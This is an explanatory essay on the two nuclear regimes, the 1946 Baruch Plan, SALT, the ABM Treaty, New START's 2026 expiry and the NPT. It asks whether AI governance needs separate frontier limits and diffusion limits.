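# Two nuclear regimes, arms control between great powers and nonproliferation to newcomers, and whether AI governance needs both

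## Background: two kinds of nuclear treaty and the question they raise for AI

Two sets of rules govern nuclear weapons. In one, the states with the largest arsenals agree to limit them, as the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) did in treaties from SALT to New START. The other is meant to keep more states from building nuclear weapons, chiefly through the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and restrictions on what exporting states may sell.

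*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for models of how to govern artificial intelligence (AI). Their proposals range from deterrence between rival AI powers to controls on advanced chips patterned on those for bomb material. Whether AI also needs two sets of rules depends partly on why the nuclear rules split in two. The first serious plan for nuclear rules, in 1946, was for a single regime that covered everyone.

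### Bombs and arsenals

A nuclear explosive works by fission. A neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these split further nuclei. Very few materials, called fissile, can sustain this chain reaction fast enough for a bomb. The two that matter in practice are uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and weapon programmes usually enrich uranium until that share is around 90 percent. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. A reactor makes it out of uranium, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the used fuel.

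Getting this material is the hard part of building a first bomb. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, calls highly enriched uranium and plutonium the limiting factor. Knowledge of how to build the weapon did not stay secret for long, but the plants that produce the material take years to build and are much harder to hide than a design on paper.

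A nuclear arsenal consists of warheads, which are the explosive devices, and delivery vehicles, which are the missiles and aircraft that carry them to their targets. States build many of both for deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unbearable retaliation. Deterrence works only if enough weapons would survive a first strike to hit back, an ability strategists call second-strike capability.

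This is why the make-up of an arsenal matters as well as its size. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, with one warhead per missile, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. An attacker who fired everything would destroy 50 silos and have nothing left, while the victim would still have 50 missiles. If each missile carried ten warheads instead, the attacker could destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve. Each side would then have a reason to fire first in a crisis. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2026) traces the temptation to "use or lose" nuclear weapons to missiles of this type.

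Nine states have nuclear weapons. The NPT recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other four are Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six warheads and then dismantled them.

### The two tracks

In arms control, states that already have large nuclear arsenals agree to limit them but not to give them up. There are usually only two parties, and they negotiate how many warheads, missiles and bombers each may have and what sort of missile defence is allowed. Each accepts limits because the other does, so each needs a way to check that the other complies, which negotiators call verification. These treaties do not restrict states outside them.

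The nonproliferation track concerns who may have any nuclear weapons. Its threshold is the first working bomb, whether the leading powers have two thousand warheads or sixty thousand. States without the bomb promise not to acquire one. They also accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons. Exporting states also control the supply of materials and equipment needed for a first bomb. The bargain is openly unequal because it allows only five members to keep nuclear weapons.

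Robichaud judges that efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to new states have done better than efforts to limit the growth of existing arsenals. Only three states have acquired the bomb since India's 1974 test, and one of those gave it up. But the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended.

### The single plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out a position on the international control of atomic energy. The committee passed the analysis to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, was their physicist, and the other three were industrial executives. The result is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal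 Report.

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) began with the idea that most people had at the time, which was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to enforce the ban. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, they unanimously rejected it, mainly because building a reactor and building a bomb involve many of the same steps. If states may mine uranium and make plutonium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to establish what those states intend to do with the materials, and intentions are easy to conceal.

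The practical objections were nearly as serious. One enrichment plant of the kind then in use would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of scientists and probably students. Few able people would want the job. An agency that only policed would also fall behind the technology, and its staff could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they didn't know about. Finally, a government that feared its neighbour was cheating would have a strong motive to cheat first.

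So Barnard and colleagues proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority, rather than individual nations, do all the dangerous work. They counted an activity as dangerous if it supplied raw material, produced plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, or turned these into weapons. The Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the enrichment plants and the plutonium-producing reactors, and be the only body to conduct research on atomic explosives. States and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical and scientific work with radioactive tracers, small research reactors, and power reactors that ran on "denatured" fuel. This fuel would be adulterated so that nobody could make an effective bomb from it without a difficult separation step.

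When only the Authority may own and run uranium mines, an inspector just has to find out whether anyone else has opened one. Any such mine is a violation whatever its purpose, so nobody has to wait for evidence of misuse. Barnard and colleagues thought that under these conditions a secret programme running all the way from mine to bomb would be too large to hide.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report admitted that the Authority it proposed could not defend its plants against the country where they stood. It therefore recommended spreading plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have similar facilities on theirs. This kept a kind of deterrence. No country would have a bomb, but several would be close to being able to build one, and a seizure would start a race from roughly equal positions.

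This was a single regime because the same prohibition that stopped newcomers from starting would eventually have taken away the United States' bombs, stockpiles and plants.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his one major change was to add enforcement, which the consultants had deliberately left out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted punishment for violators to be certain, with no veto. The UN Charter lets each of the five permanent members of the Security Council block its action, so his demand would have stopped Moscow from using its veto to protect itself or an ally.

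Baruch's case rested partly on how quickly a country could build a bomb. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he estimated that a country starting from nothing would need several years, while one that seized an Authority plant might need 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He also said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock after an adequate system of control was working and the penalties were in place.

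Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal that reversed the order. It began with a convention against possessing, producing or using atomic weapons. It would also eliminate existing stocks, as the US ambassador in Moscow recorded in a telegram (Smith, 1946). Measures to ensure compliance would follow only after the ban had taken effect. Gromyko refused any weakening of the veto.

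The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over the order of the plan's steps because it determined who would be exposed, and for how long. The Authority's first task was to gain control of raw materials everywhere, so foreign geologists would be working on Soviet territory while the United States still had its bombs. Barnard and colleagues had assured Washington that if the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still hold a favourable position in atomic weapons. The Soviet Union objected to that same advantage. Vyacheslav Molotov, its foreign minister, told the General Assembly in October that the plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly.

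A better schedule probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway examined cables from Stalin's own files and found that Soviet leaders paid close attention to how their position looked. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose verification as such. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but placed it within the Security Council, where the veto applied. Holloway thinks Stalin was trying to offer a coherent alternative and deny the Americans a political advantage. That does not necessarily mean Stalin wanted an agreement or thought one possible. Forty years later Gromyko was certain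 that Stalin would not have given up a Soviet bomb, and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up the American ones.

That is one participant's recollection, but it fits a private remark from 1946, when the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told an aide to Baruch that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. American officials were no more flexible. According to the Department of Energy history, they disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the Authority itself or on the stages, because they saw the bomb as their counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe.

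At the end of December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

### From 1946 to 2026

No later agreement tried to cover both the leaders' arsenals and everyone else's ambitions in this way. The main dates are these:

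- 1946: Acheson-Lilienthal Report and Baruch Plan
- 1949: first Soviet nuclear test
- 1957: founding of the IAEA
- 1968: NPT (in force from 1970)
- 1972: SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty
- 1974: India's first test, and the start of the talks that produced the Nuclear Suppliers Group
- 1979: SALT II
- 1987: Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty
- 1991: START I
- 1993: START II
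- 1997: the IAEA's Additional Protocol, for wider inspections
- 2002: US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty
- 2010: New START
- 5 February 2026: expiry of New START, with no successor

### The AI terms and the question

A modern AI model is a large neural network whose abilities depend on its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training. Robichaud expects computing power to be the nearest thing AI has to enriched uranium, because server clusters are so big and expensive that they can be located and observed. An observer would still struggle to tell whether a cluster was doing something harmful.

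A frontier model is among the most capable at a given time, and a trailing model is one behind it. The terms describe rank rather than danger, although some authors combine the two. Hatz, for example, uses "frontier AI" for highly capable models that could have dangerous capabilities. Keeping them separate helps because if some level of a skill, such as designing pathogens, is dangerous, it is dangerous in any model that has it, and a trailing model may reach that level a year after the frontier did.

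Capabilities can move from leaders to followers in several ways. A follower may train a comparable model later, perhaps more cheaply. A developer may publish its model's weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Someone may steal unpublished weights. A follower may also use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones, without seeing the stronger model's weights.

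AI governance could include two kinds of limit. A frontier limit is one that the leading developers or their governments accept on their own most advanced work, such as a cap on training compute. A diffusion limit is meant to stop more actors from reaching a given capability, for instance by restricting chip exports or the release of model weights. The question is whether these limits need separate rules, as caps on nuclear arsenals and barriers to a first bomb did.

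The nuclear record suggests that AI governance needs both kinds of treaty, since a lower ceiling on American and Russian warheads does not by itself take away any of the uranium that a tenth nuclear state would need. But the comparison is weakest here, because a warhead in a Russian silo does not help a newcomer's engineers, whereas a frontier model can greatly help a follower who distils it or obtains its weights. Limiting frontier models might therefore also slow the spread of AI capabilities. One rule could then partly serve both purposes, though it would do little about dangerous capabilities that trailing models already have. Another option is a single international body in charge of everything dangerous, an idea from 1946 that Hatz notes Emery-Xu and colleagues revived for emerging technologies in 2024. Whether AI needs both kinds of treaty depends largely on how far below the frontier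 the dangerous thresholds lie and how quickly followers catch up.

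## Treaties that cap the leading arsenals: SALT, the ABM Treaty and New START

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their own arsenals more than twenty years after the Baruch Plan failed. By then each could destroy the other, and neither was offering to disarm, so they negotiated ceilings, which are limits on how many of a given weapon each side may have. The ceilings can be equal, or they can differ when, for example, one side's lead in missiles offsets the other's lead in bombers. Negotiators also have to decide which weapons to count, and in the first agreement that decision mattered more than the numbers.

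### The launcher freeze of 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. On 26 May 1972, President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Interim Agreement, or SALT I, in Moscow. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles for five years while the two sides worked on a more complete agreement. A launcher is either a silo for an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or a missile tube in a submarine. The figures below come from the treaty text and commentary in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021).

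| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, finished or under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

Each side could reach its maximum number of submarine missile tubes only by scrapping an equal number of old launchers, which meant 54 ICBM silos for the United States and 210 launchers for the Soviet Union. The freeze therefore held the United States to 1,710 launchers and left the Soviet Union with roughly 650 more. SALT I did not limit bombers or warheads, and the United States was ahead in both.

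Both sides could still replace old missiles with better ones, within limits, but they could not convert silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones. This rule was aimed at the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile of the time. The delegations never agreed on how big a heavy missile was, so on the day of signing the Americans read out their own definition and trusted the Soviet side to take account of it. After failing to get a ban on mobile ICBMs, the Americans likewise announced that they would consider any deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

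Under SALT I, each side would check on the other by "national technical means" rather than by sending inspectors. The term was a euphemism that covered American reconnaissance satellites, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

This explains why the negotiators counted launchers. A silo is large and fixed in place, and a satellite can photograph it while crews are still digging. Missiles are much harder to count. *The Fateful Illusions of SALT II*, an article hostile to the talks, says that no satellite camera could see through a factory roof, that Soviet crews often moved missiles out at night, and that cloud frequently covered the four main plants. A limit on missiles alone would also have been easy to evade. As the Congressional Research Service (1982) pointed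 out, a country that gave up missiles but kept their silos could secretly put new missiles in them.

A study from the files of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, adds that a limit on the number of launchers is easier to monitor than a limit on the type of warhead they carry. It also warns that SALT's ban on concealment covered a declining share of the features of an arsenal that mattered for stability. The most important feature the ban did not cover was the number of warheads on each missile.

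### More warheads on the same missiles

The United States began testing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) in 1968. A missile with MIRVs releases several warheads in flight and sends each to a different target. Its silo looks much like any other from above. SALT I did not limit MIRVs, so a side could double or triple its warheads without adding launchers.

American officials knew this when they signed. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) draws on a June 1972 letter in which Alexander Haig, deputy to the national security adviser Henry Kissinger, told Ronald Reagan that the 1,710 American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads and the more numerous Soviet missiles about 3,700. Gerard Smith, who led the US arms control agency, had argued for a MIRV ban three years earlier. He warned that if an agreement left some weapons unrestricted,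 the arms race would shift to those weapons.

Kissinger told the Senate that the American lead in warheads would survive even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. The Soviet Union began deploying them in 1974 and, by Kieninger's account, added about 500 warheads a year to its ICBMs. According to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*, the two arsenals grew by 12,000 warheads in the decade after SALT I. Putting several warheads on each missile also gave both sides more reason to strike first in a crisis.

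Kissinger later conceded in an essay, Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, that MIRVs had "doomed the SALT approach". He recalled that the MIRV was the only funded offensive programme that could answer the Soviet build-up, and that Moscow had ignored American hints about a ban. He had also doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American silos any time soon. That doubt proved the most damaging, because the United States gave up a chance of a ban for a lead that lasted only a few years. It is much less clear whether Moscow would have accepted a ban in 1970, when it had no MIRVs and would have been giving up the right to catch up.

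### What SALT II, the INF Treaty and START I added

In November 1974 the two sides agreed on a framework for SALT II that allowed each of them 2,400 missiles and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*. The treaty they signed in June 1979 lowered the overall ceiling to 2,250. It counted bombers for the first time and limited new types of missile as well as total numbers. But Menges, in *What SALT II Doesn't Do*, calculated that 1,320 MIRVed systems would still allow each side more than 13,200 warheads. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after the signing.

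The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. It also let each country inspect the other's bases on a larger scale than any earlier treaty between them. Inspectors can verify a total ban more easily than a cap, because a single missile proves a violation. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

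START I, signed in July 1991, was the first treaty to make large cuts in long-range weapons. It allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers with 6,000 warheads, of which 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. The Reagan administration had proposed a limit of 5,000 missile warheads nine years earlier, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Limits of Arm Control*. To account for MIRVs, negotiators assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, and every missile of that type counted as carrying that number. Inspectors could then check that no missile carried more. The count was approximate, but because the treaty capped warheads as well as launchers, a side could no longer freely add warheads to a fixed number of launchers.

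### Why the ABM Treaty limited defences

In the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences because deterrence depends on the weapons that survive a first strike, and missile defences can stop those weapons most easily.

Suppose a country has 1,000 deployed warheads and a surprise attack would destroy 800 of them. The remaining 200 are its deterrent. Its rival then builds 150 interceptors, each with a 0.8 probability of stopping one warhead. On average they stop 120, so about 80 warheads get through. To get 200 through, the country needs 320 surviving warheads. If one warhead in five still survives the first strike, it must deploy 1,600, which is 600 more than it had.

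More generally, the number of extra warheads is the number of interceptors times their success rate, divided by the share of warheads that survive:

extra warheads = (150 × 0.8) ÷ 0.2 = 600

So each interceptor prompts the other side to deploy four more warheads. The side that built the interceptors then has a new problem, because the 600 warheads could be used as easily for a first strike as for retaliation. It may want more missiles to destroy them, or more interceptors.

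The same interceptors would do little against a full-strength attack. If all 1,000 warheads came at once, about 880 would get through. The defence would reduce a first strike by 12 percent but a retaliatory strike by 60 percent, so it is most useful to a country that strikes first. Its builders may not plan to do so, but their rival cannot be sure of that. Kissinger told the Senate in 1972 that a defence able to blunt the other side's retaliation would be extremely dangerous.

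The figures are only illustrative. Real planners don't know what share of interceptors would succeed or what share of their own weapons would survive, and they have good reason to assume the worst about both. That tends to raise the number of extra warheads.

The ABM Treaty allowed each side 200 interceptors, 100 around its capital and 100 at a field of ICBM silos at least 1,300 kilometres away. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site and 100 interceptors. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and the Soviet Union chose Moscow. The treaty also banned mobile, sea-based and space-based systems, and interceptors carrying several independently guided warheads. At a success rate of 0.8, 100 interceptors would stop 80 warheads. If a fifth of Haig's 5,900 American warheads had survived an attack and been fired in return, about 1,100 would still have got through.

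Under the ABM Treaty, the two governments also promised not to give other countries blueprints or technical descriptions for building the systems it limited. Without this promise, either government could have helped an ally build a defence that the treaty barred it from building itself. This shows that a treaty between two leading powers can restrict the spread of a technology, although the aim here was to protect the bargain between them.

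The United States also linked the two agreements of 1972. Gerard Smith stated on its behalf that if no fuller treaty on offensive weapons followed within five years, that could be grounds for leaving the ABM Treaty. No such treaty followed in that time, but the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty for another quarter of a century.

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, six months after President George W. Bush gave notice. His administration mainly wanted to defend the country against a few missiles from a state such as North Korea, rather than Russia, but the treaty forbade a defence of the whole national territory. A day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on ICBMs but had never entered into force.

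The arms race that the worked example would predict did not follow immediately. The United States built only a few dozen long-range interceptors, and the two countries had also just signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT), which set a limit of 2,200 deployed warheads. But Russia did invest in weapons designed to get past defences, such as a nuclear-powered cruise missile. President Putin presented several of them in 2018 and described them as a response to the American withdrawal.

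### What New START limited and how each side checked

START I expired in December 2009, and its inspections ended with it. SORT had no verification measures of its own. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, it took effect on 5 February 2011, and both countries met its limits by the deadline seven years later. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, set out three ceilings for each side:

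- 1,550 warheads on deployed long-range missiles and bombers
- 700 deployed ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers in all, deployed or not

The third limit was meant to prevent a sudden build-up. Without it, a country could have kept hundreds of empty silos and spare bombers within the rules and loaded them quickly once it decided to leave the treaty.

For missiles, New START replaced START I's fixed number of warheads per missile type with a count of the warheads actually loaded. It counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many bombs and cruise missiles the bomber could carry. Neither side kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so counting loaded weapons would have given zero, and the negotiators settled on one. This rule made the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads looser than it looked. The Federation of American Scientists' *The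 Aftermath* estimates that the United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons for its bombers, but a fleet of 60 bombers would count as only 60 warheads toward the limit.

The two countries regularly exchanged data on where their weapons were and how many warheads they carried, and they notified each other of changes. Inspectors checked these declarations at short notice. They could choose a missile and have the host show them how many re-entry vehicles (the cones that hold the warheads) it carried. Liang and Kimball call New START the first treaty to provide for such a direct count.

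Before the pandemic there were eighteen New START inspections a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026). The rules were so detailed that they gave inspectors the right to bring two rolls of adhesive tape. Each side could use ten of its yearly visits on bases with deployed weapons. Suppose a country had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and each visit checked one missile at random. The chance of catching at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, rising to about 88 percent over two years. Inspections could miss a small violation for a while, but they would probably catch one large enough to change the balance.

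Satellites remained part of the system, and each side again promised to leave the other's alone. A standing commission dealt with disputes.

New START's limits did not cover missile defence. In the preamble, the United States and Russia acknowledged that offensive and defensive weapons are connected and stated that existing defences did not undermine either side's deterrent, though this covered only the defences in place in 2010.

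### Suspension and expiry

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Presidents Biden and Putin extended the treaty in February 2021, two days before it would have expired, using the only extension it allowed. Russia invaded Ukraine a year later. On 28 February 2023 it formally notified the United States that it was suspending inspections and data exchanges, and the United States responded in kind. Putin said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and arms control talks included Britain and France. Russia said it would still keep to the numerical limits.

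Russia seems to have stayed more or less within New START's warhead limit after suspending its participation in the treaty. The State Department judged that Russia was probably close to the limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year, but not by a large one. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this assessment relied on satellites and other intelligence, without inspectors on the ground. A year and a half after the suspension, intelligence was therefore still good enough to rule out a large violation, but it could no longer settle whether there had been a small one.

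On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for one more year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include verification. Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally answered. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Trump called that day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal six-month understanding. Putin's spokesman confirmed this, but American officials did not.

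Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state responsible for arms control, said that New START had left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range tactical weapons, in which Russia has a large numerical lead. China replied that it would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage and that the two largest nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first.

Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. The one-year period Putin offered ends in February 2027.

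According to the Federation of American Scientists, there is now no treaty limit on strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. That is true of the series of agreements as a whole, but the series had gaps. SALT I expired in 1977, SALT II never entered into force, and START I did not take effect until December 1994. After SALT I expired, Washington and Moscow observed the SALT limits largely by choice until Reagan abandoned them in 1986. Restraint has therefore lasted for years without a treaty, which is some reason not to expect a sudden arms race. But in those years the two governments usually had talks under way or a signed treaty awaiting ratification, and in 2026 they have neither.

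### The Shenzhen meeting and the talks that may follow

Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. It was the first summit of the three countries with the largest nuclear arsenals. Their joint declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has four short points. In the last, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

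They set no date for it and named no limits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no plans for the three-way arms control talks that Trump has wanted since his first term. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had already agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and the five nuclear-weapon states repeated it in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine.

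Russian officials quickly lowered expectations. In Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026), published the next day, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said he had no grounds to say that Russia would enter a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or in a group of three, but said the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer. Five days later, in Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026), Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said he expected diplomats to keep working on what the leaders had discussed and perhaps to return to nuclear risks.

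These statements are compatible. Governments can discuss confidence-building measures that reduce risks, such as hotlines or advance notice of missile tests, without negotiating the size of anyone's arsenal. So far, such measures are the most that Shenzhen has promised. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points to one possible change. Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any arms control, though an omission from one speech is weak evidence of a new policy.

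The three countries already had a forum for talks. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states have met occasionally since 2010, most recently in New York in October. American and Chinese officials have also held quiet talks this year about China's arsenal and an American allegation that China conducted a small nuclear test in 2020. None of this has led to negotiations on limits. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, wrote in Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there were still no such negotiations with Russia or China in any format.

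### How many weapons there are

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,000 in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated the total at about 12,200 in January 2025. Russia had roughly 5,500 and the United States 5,200, including more than a thousand on each side waiting to be dismantled.

The treaties account for only part of the decline. None of them capped the total stockpile. New START covered only deployed long-range weapons and left out warheads in storage and all tactical ones. Many of the largest reductions came from decisions that each government made on its own around the end of the Cold War, when both withdrew thousands of tactical weapons.

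Warheads in reserve matter more now that the limit on deployed warheads is gone. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both countries could nearly double their deployed forces with warheads they already have. American crews could load bombers within days or weeks. Loading the submarines would take many months because each has to return to port, and they could realistically carry 400 to 500 more warheads. The American ICBM force could go from 400 warheads to 800, but more slowly. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its ICBMs and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The federation's analysts think a maximum increase is very unlikely on either side.

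### Did the ceilings change anything?

Sceptics have long argued that rivals agree only to limits they would have kept anyway, and go on competing in whatever the limits leave out. SALT I offers plenty of evidence for this view. Kissinger wrote in his Time essay that the American totals were exactly the force levels the Pentagon had chosen long before anyone thought of arms control. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) recommends the deal because it would interrupt Soviet programmes and leave American ones alone, including MIRVs. Nixon said more bluntly in private that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves." According to the notes, Congress would not have paid for the full American missile defence system, so the United States could not have built some of what it gave up in the ABM Treaty.

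A speaker in The New York Review of Books thought SALT I probably gave the United States some incentive to develop cruise missiles, because the agreement covered only launchers for ballistic missiles.

But the same briefing notes are evidence against the claim that SALT I changed nothing. The Soviet Union was still adding ICBMs after the United States had stopped, and according to the notes, Soviet programmes could have become a serious threat at their current pace even without MIRVs. A freeze could therefore have constrained the Soviet Union considerably, even though it had little effect on the United States. No one can know how many more silos the Soviet Union would have dug without the freeze, and SALT I plainly did not stop the growth in warheads.

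The sceptics' case is weaker against New START. It counted warheads, so neither side could get round it by putting more of them on the same missiles. It also appears to have held forces down. The United States disabled four launch tubes on each of its missile submarines to comply, and Congress has since set aside $62 million for work that includes reopening them. The Federation of American Scientists believes that Russia took warheads off several types of ICBM for the same reason. Both countries planned their modernisation assuming that the other would stay within the limits. Some of the restraint would probably have happened anyway, since the United States had its own reasons for putting a single warhead on each ICBM, but a treaty that only recorded what both sides wanted would not have required anyone to disable launch tubes.

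New START's inspections were useful whatever limits the treaty set. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the negotiations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that without inspections, intelligence estimates would widen from a narrow figure to a range, and commanders would ask for more weapons to cover the top of it. Inspections therefore give a ceiling some effect even when both sides are content with it, because each can plan against the force its rival has rather than the largest force it might have.

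The competition did move elsewhere, into tactical weapons and the systems that Russia designed to evade defences. That is a real drawback of any limit that covers only some weapons, but it doesn't show that the limited weapons would have stayed at the same level without a limit. The next few years will test this better than argument can, because both countries now have the spare warheads and no legal reason to leave them in storage. If deployed forces stay near 1,550 warheads, the sceptics will have been largely right about New START.

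## The NPT and supplier controls: keeping other states below the threshold

New START let the United States and Russia deploy up to 1,550 warheads each. The NPT allows none for members other than the five nuclear-weapon states, so no one has to negotiate whether one side's bombers make up for another's missiles.

Inspectors need earlier warning to enforce a ban than to enforce a ceiling. A few missiles above a limit of 700 barely change the balance, so there is still time to respond when inspectors find them. But if they find a finished bomb in a country that promised to have none, they are too late. Nonproliferation therefore focuses on what a country needs before it can build a bomb, above all highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

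### What the members promise

The core of the bargain is in four short articles, which UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* gives in full:

- Article I: the nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help any other state make or acquire them.
- Article II: all other members promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them.
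- Article III: those other members accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Every member, including the five, also promises not to export such material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under safeguards.
- Article IV: every member keeps an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members able to help others develop it promise to do so.

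Article VI adds a promise to negotiate on disarmament.

Article IV is nearly the opposite of the 1946 plan, which would have taken enrichment and plutonium production out of national control. The NPT lets any member do both, as long as inspectors can monitor the plants. Robichaud points out in his Asterisk essay that a state can therefore keep all its commitments and still be very close to having a weapon.

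The treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only countries that tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified with a test in October 1964. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. Changing the date would require the approval of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states. Because the date is fixed, no country can improve its legal position by building a bomb.

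Article X lets a member withdraw from the treaty if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. It has to give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and say what the events are, but nobody has to accept the explanation. A country could therefore learn to enrich uranium while complying with the treaty and then withdraw.

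North Korea is the only state that has tried to withdraw from the NPT. It joined in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992, and inspectors soon concluded that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In March 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

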